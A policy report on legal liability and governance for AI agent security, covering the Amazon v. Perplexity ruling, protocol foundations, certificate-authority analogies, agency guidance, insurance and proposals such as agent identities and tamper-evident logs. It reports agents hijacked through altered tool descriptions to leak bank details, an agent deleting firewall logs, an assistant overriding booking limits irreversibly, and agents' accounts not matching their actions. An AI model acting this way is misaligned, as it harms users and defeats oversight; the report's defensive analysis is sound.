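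Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of those accounts while the case continued.

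The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and worried that Amazon's reading could make it a crime merely to use an AI browser.

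The court decided who had accessed the website, so it didn't need to settle whether a customer's permission overrides the website's refusal. An agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers could still fall under the *Power Ventures* rule. The digital rights group EFF, which had submitted a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right because users operate the tool.

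A rule based on which computer sends a request is easy to apply, but it may treat two similar assistants differently. It also gives developers a reason to run agents through users' browsers, where websites may find it harder to distinguish them from people. Perplexity had declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognise Comet. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how the hacking statute applies to such agents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an agent.

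Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see users' passwords.

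*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law.

Websites may have a stronger case under contract law, since the Ninth Circuit stated that Amazon could still enforce its terms. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won an appeal under the hacking statute but later accepted a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ had accepted that agreement itself, whereas Amazon's popup to Muse users cites terms "to which our customers have agreed". A shopper could therefore lose an account because of how an assistant behaves, even if the shopper can't control whether the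 assistant identifies itself.

The ruling may leave the supplier in the invoice example with nobody to hold liable under the hacking law. If the assistant ran on the bookkeeper's computer, she accessed the supplier's system, but unintentionally. If it ran on its developer's servers, the developer may have accessed the system, but also unintentionally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The supplier would probably do better to sue the building firm for negligence or for breaking any contract between them.

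### US state laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar companies and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

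These laws apply to a handful of model providers, but not to the building firm, the registry, the tool's author or a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model. California's definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the break-in at the Medicare portal would not clearly qualify. Neither law gives victims a right to sue.

Another California law, AB 316, may help ordinary victims more. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to small firms as well as large laboratories. The victim must still prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

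### Whom the building firm could sue

Suppose the invoice tool's description changes overnight, the assistant sends a thief the firm's bank details, and the thief steals $50,000. The table lists the firm's main options under common law.

| Defendant | Claim | What the firm must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's author | Fraud if the author planted the instruction; otherwise negligence | Who changed the description, and with what intent or lack of care | Finding an author who can pay |
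| Assistant's developer | Breach of contract or negligence | That it left out a promised or reasonable safeguard that would have stopped the theft | The limit on liability in its terms |
| IT contractor | Breach of contract or negligence | That a competent contractor would have rejected or monitored the tool | The tool looked harmless when he installed it |
| Model provider | Negligence | That reasonable training or testing would have prevented this attack | Purely financial loss, and no direct contract |
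| Registry | Negligence | That it owed users a duty and ignored a warning | Its terms and section 230 |
| Protocol foundation | Negligence | That a flaw in its official code caused the theft | The open-source licence and its distance from the firm |

The firm's claims against the developer and the contractor look the most promising, because it has contracts with both. The bookkeeper lost nothing, so she has no claim for the stolen money. If the thief also steals from a supplier whose details were in the mailbox, the supplier can sue the firm, which is normally liable for mistakes its staff make at work.

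A civil claimant usually has to show that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. As a result, a party that skipped the more cost-effective precaution can escape liability. In the invented example from the section on principles, the host's sandbox stopped 60% of losses and the registry's scan stopped 40%, but the scan cost less per dollar of loss prevented. Without better evidence about the particular attack, a court could make a host that had no sandbox pay for the whole theft and a registry that didn't scan pay nothing.

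### Strict liability, negligence or contract

Under strict liability, the building firm wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a model or a company it can't inspect. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop favoured assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability, so that each party could choose safeguards and price its risk. But it is hard to decide whom to make liable when several products contribute to one loss. If the host always paid, it might connect only to tools from large companies. The workshop's participants similarly expected platforms that bear liability to limit what agents can do.

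Negligence avoids some of this by making parties pay only if they were careless. The standard of care can also rise as better defences become available, without a new statute. But courts set it one case at a time, usually years after the harm, and agent developers need to know now whether a changed tool description requires new approval. Lawsuits are also expensive. A firm won't sue over a $50,000 theft if lawyers and expert witnesses would cost it $80,000, so the developer will have little reason to fear a claim.

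Contracts can be much more precise. A bank and the assistant's developer can agree who reviews each update, who receives alerts at night and how much each pays after a failure. They can revise the terms as agents change, and a customer that needs little protection doesn't have to pay for more. But small customers like the building firm can't negotiate these terms, and outsiders like the supplier have no contract with the developer.

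## Who could set and enforce a shared security policy?

Contracts do little to protect small firms and outsiders, but a policy that every host, registry and tool author had to follow would protect them too. Somebody would need the power to write the rules, check who follows them and exclude those who don't. Each of the four main candidates has only part of that power.

| Candidate | Making rules | Checking compliance | Excluding offenders |
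|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol foundations | Strong for message formats and official code | Can test SDKs, but not most products | Weak, because anyone may use an open protocol |
| Dominant hosts and platforms | Strong for their own products | Strong for whatever connects to them | Strong, because they can refuse to connect |
| Governments | Strong within their borders, but slow | Strong if the regulator has enough staff | Fines, bans and loss of public contracts |
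| Large buyers and insurers | Strong in their own contracts | Moderate, through audits and questionnaires | Can refuse to buy or insure |

### Who decides at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP, A2A and four other projects. It has four levels of membership, and members that pay higher fees get more say. Bucknall and colleagues report that its charter allows at most eight platinum members. The same eight companies have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

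Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. All the gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none. The eight platinum members, about 3% of the foundation's 247 members, fill eight of the nine seats. Only platinum members appoint people to the technical committee. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, because they contributed the founding projects.

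MCP also has two lead maintainers of its own, who hold "ultimate authority" over the protocol for life. Under them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to this structure, and the community has no procedure for removing them. One of them also chairs the foundation's technical committee, so a member's complaint to the committee about MCP would go partly to someone who leads MCP.

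Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or refuse a security measure that didn't suit them, though they don't claim that anyone has abused this power. Other foundations under the Linux Foundation share power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, for example, gives silver members up to three board seats and has a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. PyTorch, a project for building AI models, also has a long-serving leader, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

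A small group can settle arguments quickly and push a security feature through even when many developers would rather not do the work. The MCP maintainers showed they could impose a disruptive change when they removed sessions in July 2026. Unhappy developers may copy the code and start a rival protocol, though many of the companies that might support one already back MCP. That option doesn't help the building firm, which depends on the protocol but doesn't develop it.

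### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the internet's main protocols. It has no members, and anyone can join one of its working groups. These groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of a formal vote. Participants often hum to show support, and the chair judges whether the group agrees and makes sure it has dealt with objections.

Each year, the IETF randomly selects ten volunteers to appoint members of its main leadership bodies, usually for two-year terms. The volunteers must meet certain conditions, such as having attended three of the last five meetings. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same way, and that committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. A company can't buy a seat on either committee, but it can improve its chances by sending more staff to meetings.

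The IETF treats everyone as an individual, but large companies pay employees to work on standards full-time and still have a lot of influence. Research cited by Bucknall and colleagues found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards documents from 2010 to 2019. Critics also describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations out. Somebody who maintains a free invoice tool in the evenings would find it hard to attend three meetings, and harder still to win an argument at one.

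The recall process makes the IETF's leaders accountable to other engineers, unlike MCP's leaders. But it gives the IETF no power over companies that ignore its standards. A fairer way of choosing leaders might produce better rules for agents, but someone else would still have to get companies to follow them.

### What made HTTPS spread

A security standard can take many years to spread. HTTPS became a standard in 2000 and was still far from universal in 2017. Websites that took payments adopted it early because the card industry required it. Other website owners had to buy a certificate and complete a set-up that researchers called "notoriously difficult", and they had little reason to do so because eavesdropping mostly harmed their visitors.

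Bucknall and colleagues explain that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, eventually helped websites adopt HTTPS by offering free certificates and making them easier to install. Browser warnings gave website owners a reason to switch, and the US government required its own websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say which mattered most or whether any one of them would have been enough.

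DNSSEC, which protects the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, has spread even more slowly. It dates from 2005, but adoption is still below 10%. Browsers don't warn people when a website lacks it, so site owners lose no visitors by going without it. A new security rule in MCP could easily spread just as slowly if tool authors found it hard to follow and hosts treated servers the same whether or not they followed it.

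### How browser makers discipline certificate authorities

When the bookkeeper visits her bank's website, her browser must verify that the site belongs to the bank's domain. A certificate authority checks who controls the domain and signs a certificate that links the domain to a public key. Each browser uses a list of trusted authorities chosen by its maker or the maker of the operating system. If the certificate can't be traced to an authority on the list, the browser shows a warning that deters most visitors.

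To stay on the list, an authority has to follow common rules, pass yearly audits and publish reports of its mistakes. Major browsers also require certificates to appear in public logs. The bank can search these logs for a certificate that somebody else obtained in its name.

Browser makers can put a certificate authority out of business by no longer trusting its certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within a month. After Symantec, a much larger authority, repeatedly broke the rules, Google and Mozilla announced in 2017 that they would withdraw trust in stages, because a sudden removal would have disrupted many websites. Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from another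 large authority, Entrust.

This system works without a court or a new law, but it gives Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla great power over other companies. Google even runs its own certificate authority. The public audits and incident reports let outsiders judge whether a removal was fair.

### Whether hosts could discipline registries

The companies behind the most popular host applications could agree to require similar things of registries. A registry might have to keep a public record of every listing and deletion, label confirmed malware and respond to reports within a day. An outside auditor could submit harmless test cases to check whether the registry met these requirements. Hosts would stop installing new tools from a registry that failed, but leave existing tools running while customers found replacements.

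Unlike a registry, though, a certificate authority makes a narrow claim about who controls a domain, and the domain's owner can often prove when that claim is false. A registry can carefully check and list a tool that later turns malicious, as postmark-mcp did. Hosts should therefore punish a registry for ignoring reports or skipping checks it promised to make, but not for every bad tool it lists.

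Exclusion would also have less effect, because many hosts let people add a tool server by pasting a few lines into a configuration file, whereas a browser checks the certificate of every HTTPS site its user visits. The SDK warnings that Bucknall and colleagues suggest would also cover servers that no registry lists, but people who approve most prompts would probably click through many of the warnings too.

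The conflict of interest that affects curated directories would arise here too, and several of the companies involved also sit on the foundation's board. They could exclude a small rival for missing an audit but excuse one another for doing the same. Among browser makers, Mozilla partly balances the others because it is owned by a non-profit and discusses its decisions in public, but agent hosts have no obvious equivalent. Hosts would need at least the same safeguards as directories, such as published reasons for their decisions and an outside appeal.

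### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for information about AI agent security in January 2026. The next month, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

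NIST also published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The software company WorkOS reports that the paper builds on six existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, instead of proposing a new system. The paper leaves open what should happen when one agent starts a second that calls a third, a chain of delegation along which authority can grow. NIST plans to build a working demonstration.

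NIST took comments on the request until 9 March and on the concept paper until 2 April. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors. When Bucknall and colleagues described the programme in October 2026, they listed only the request and the concept paper as outputs, and neither document creates a security duty.

The history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) is a good argument for letting industry lead on protocol design. Formal standards bodies designed OSI by committee as a rival to the internet's protocols, and in the 1980s the European Community and companies such as IBM backed it. It became so complex that developers struggled to make different versions work together. By the early 1990s, many of its committees were organising their work by email over the internet protocols that OSI was meant to replace.

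But the OSI story is consistent with governments enforcing standards that industry develops. The US mandated HTTPS after engineers had written and tested it. NIST could similarly wait for a good method of identifying agents to emerge, and federal agencies could then refuse to buy assistants that don't support it.

### The guidance from CISA, the NSA and their allies

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), addresses developers, vendors and operators separately.

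| Stage | Main audience | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and keys; build in points where a person can step in |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test agents against attacks; allow only approved tools and versions; keep logs by default |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access; decide who owns each risk; rehearse the response to a hijacked agent |
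| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor every action; require a person's approval for high-impact actions; limit permissions to the task |

In the invoice example, the email assistant's maker is both developer and vendor, and the building firm is the operator. The division is sensible, but the last two rows often leave it unclear whether the vendor or the operator should act. For example, the agencies want fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged action. The building firm couldn't set this up, so the vendor would have to.

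The guidance has no separate advice for protocol designers or public registries. The "trusted registry" it recommends is an organisation's own list of its agents or approved components. It also advises organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but doesn't specify who should be responsible.

Its most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. If the building firm followed this strictly, it probably couldn't give an assistant access to a mailbox containing bank details. Many firms will ignore this broad warning because the product they bought is designed to work with that kind of mailbox.

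The guidance is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) expects growing pressure to comply and advises companies to document how they reduced risks. Like CoSAI's tables, the guidance could also become evidence in a negligence case.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions where necessary. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described a case in August in which an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The agency responded by reminding people of its guidance, which didn't restore the customer's place.

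### What buyers and insurers can demand

Card companies could insist on HTTPS because online shops needed to take card payments. Large buyers of agent software have similar power when a supplier needs their business. If several banks refused to buy any assistant that accepted changed tool descriptions without new approval, its developer would probably add an approval step, which it could then turn on for every customer, including the building firm.

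Insurers can reach smaller firms by setting security conditions for cover. An insurer might cover theft by a hijacked agent only if the firm kept a list of its tools, gave the agent its own login and stopped it from making payments on its own. The firm would pay a premium, and the insurer would cover some of the losses that occur even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Insurers already set conditions like these for other computer systems. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had wrongly said that it used multi-factor authentication on all its systems. The two sides then agreed to cancel it. The risk of losing cover gives firms a strong reason to answer honestly, but a small firm that misunderstands a technical question could find out only after a theft that it has no cover.

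Agent losses are also hard to insure because many firms depend on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. It can expect ten claims a year, totaling $500,000. If the losses are independent, it would receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the firms' agents use one model and a single attack hijacks them all, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $50 million. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

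An insurer could limit this risk by capping its total payout for one attack or by charging more when too many customers use the same model. It would also need reliable records of past attacks, which companies rarely share. Insurance would therefore work better once some of the other proposals were in place.

### A common map of agent systems

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) recommends a common reference architecture, which is a standard map of an agent's parts and the connections between them. The report came out of a workshop held by Schmidt Sciences, RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

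With such a map, the IT contractor could tell whether a flaw lay in the tool, the host or the connection between them, and the companies would be less likely to misunderstand one another. Industry frameworks currently use terms such as "deployer" differently. Large suppliers could contribute staff time to the work, and NIST could provide a neutral place to do it.

Nichols and colleagues use the OSI model as their example. OSI failed as a set of working protocols, but engineers still use its layers to describe where a network fault lies. A map of agents could be useful in the same modest way. The main danger is that suppliers would draw its boundaries to suit themselves, as they may have done in their own responsibility tables. Deployers and independent tool authors should therefore help draw the map.

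### Agent identities

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls the sharing of people's credentials with agents the most pressing threat. If an agent logs in to a mail system as a bookkeeper, the system's records show only the bookkeeper's name. Members of the foundation's working group reported that agents at private equity firms were using partners' logins to study possible takeovers, and that agents at insurance companies were deciding claims while logged in as human staff.

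The foundation recommends that each agent have its own credentials, linked to the software and to the person or organisation it works for. Most of these credentials should expire within minutes. Some companies instead store credentials that last four months, which gives a thief plenty of time to use them.

This would have helped the supplier whose system the assistant entered with an old password, because the password alone would not have been enough if the system accepted only agents with their own identities. Each host's developer would have to pay to add the identities, and websites to recognise them. The proposal would do less against agents that steal people's credentials, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

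It is not clear who should issue the identities. A central issuer could cancel a dangerous agent's identity everywhere at once, but it could also shut out a competitor's agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues against a central issuer because people can copy and delete agents quickly, across platforms that don't trust one another. In the paper's design, each agent's identity comes from its own cryptographic key. Further checks tie the key to a particular model, the agent's behavior and a responsible person.

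A self-made key proves only that the same holder is using it again. Somebody still has to confirm that the responsible person exists and can answer for any harm. Checking the model is also hard for an outsider when the provider runs it on its own computers and keeps it secret. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether to issue identities centrally or by another method.

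The OpenID Foundation prefers an option between these two, in which several trusted organisations vouch for others. Large companies could run their own, and small ones could use a service. The foundation has an interest in the result because it develops a standard for this, but the approach does avoid giving one company control over every agent. The trusted organisations would need the same kind of discipline as certificate authorities, since a careless one could vouch for anyone.

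Privacy is the strongest objection to any of these designs. If the assistant showed every website the same identifier, companies could combine their records and follow the bookkeeper's work across the internet. The assistant could instead use a different identifier for each site, and the issuer could connect them only after a serious incident.

### Logs that show tampering

An agent's identity is most useful when there is a reliable record of what the agent did. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the update and deletes the evidence in the logs.

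A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. The attacker could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, unless the host had already sent a recent one to somebody outside the company. That outsider would need only the hash and would never see the bookkeeper's email.

Nichols and colleagues warn that an agent's own account may not match its actions, so the host or a separate gateway should write the log. Tang and Saadé want records to show where an instruction came from and what authority the agent had at the time, so that investigators can trace both through a chain of agents. This would help settle disputes after a delegated task goes wrong. However, hashing the log can't prove that an entry was true when the host wrote it.

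The host's developer would pay to build the log, and the deployer would usually pay to store it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent logs can be very large and repetitive. The logs also contain sensitive material, so a host could keep the full text for a few weeks and a shorter record of actions for longer.

### A bill of materials for agents

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. For the email assistant, it would cover the model, the host application and every connected tool server. A deployer could use these lists to build its inventory of agents. The allied agencies already advise organisations to consult CISA's work on these lists when they buy agent systems.

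Nichols and colleagues point out that the list depends on good version numbers, which agents often lack. The model, its memory and its tools can change separately, and the operator of a remote tool server can change its code without changing the version that customers see. A useful list would therefore include a hash of each tool's description, and the host would check the hash again before using the tool.

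Suppliers would do most of the work of listing the components in their software, though tools can produce much of the list automatically. This would help people who publish free servers and have no time for paperwork. Companies may worry that a public list would show attackers which outdated components they use, but they could share it only with customers and auditors.

### Certifying tool servers

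If a tool server had a certificate, the IT contractor would know that somebody had checked the server. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated scanning and certification, much as Let's Encrypt made website certificates free. Government agencies and large companies could then require certification for their critical servers.

Free certification matters because servers change often. If a human review cost $1,000, an author who released 18 versions, about the average in *MCPEvol-Bench*, would pay $18,000 to keep a free tool certified. Many authors would give up, and companies with compliance staff would supply more of the tools. Large hosts could pay for automated checks of every version and reserve human review for tools that can move money or delete data.

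A certificate for a tool would be easy to misunderstand. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023 partly because many people thought it meant a website was trustworthy, when it meant only that the connection was secure. Thieves can get website certificates too. A tool's certificate should therefore name the exact version, the checks it passed and the date. The OpenID Foundation similarly wants marketplaces to show, in a form others can verify, how carefully they examined what they list.

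Certifiers also need a quick way to withdraw approval from a tool that becomes malicious. Otherwise, certification might make a malicious update more dangerous, because people would trust it more.

### A shared channel for incidents

Others could have warned Services Australia, the users of OpenCode and the victims of postmark-mcp sooner. With a shared channel, every large host, registry and model provider would have a contact who had to answer urgent reports within, say, a day. The channel would also send host applications a list of confirmed malicious servers. Hugging Face could have used it in July to ask the main AI companies whether the intruding agents were theirs.

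The allied agencies encourage security teams to work with AI developers and governments to collect information on threats, but they don't say who should run a common channel for sharing it. The Agentic AI Foundation already has links with many of the right companies. However, its board represents some of the companies that would have to report embarrassing incidents, so an independent non-profit might be better. The largest companies could fund it in proportion to their revenue, and small developers could use it free.

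Companies would still be tempted to read everyone else's reports and keep quiet about their own failures, because a report can lead to a lawsuit or bad press. Hosts could connect only to companies that agree to report, and governments could offer some legal protection to those that give prompt warnings. Reports should normally contain technical details such as the address of a malicious server, but not the stolen emails. Since a false report could destroy a small developer's business, whoever ran the channel would have to examine the evidence before asking hosts to block a tool, and let the developer challenge the decision quickly.
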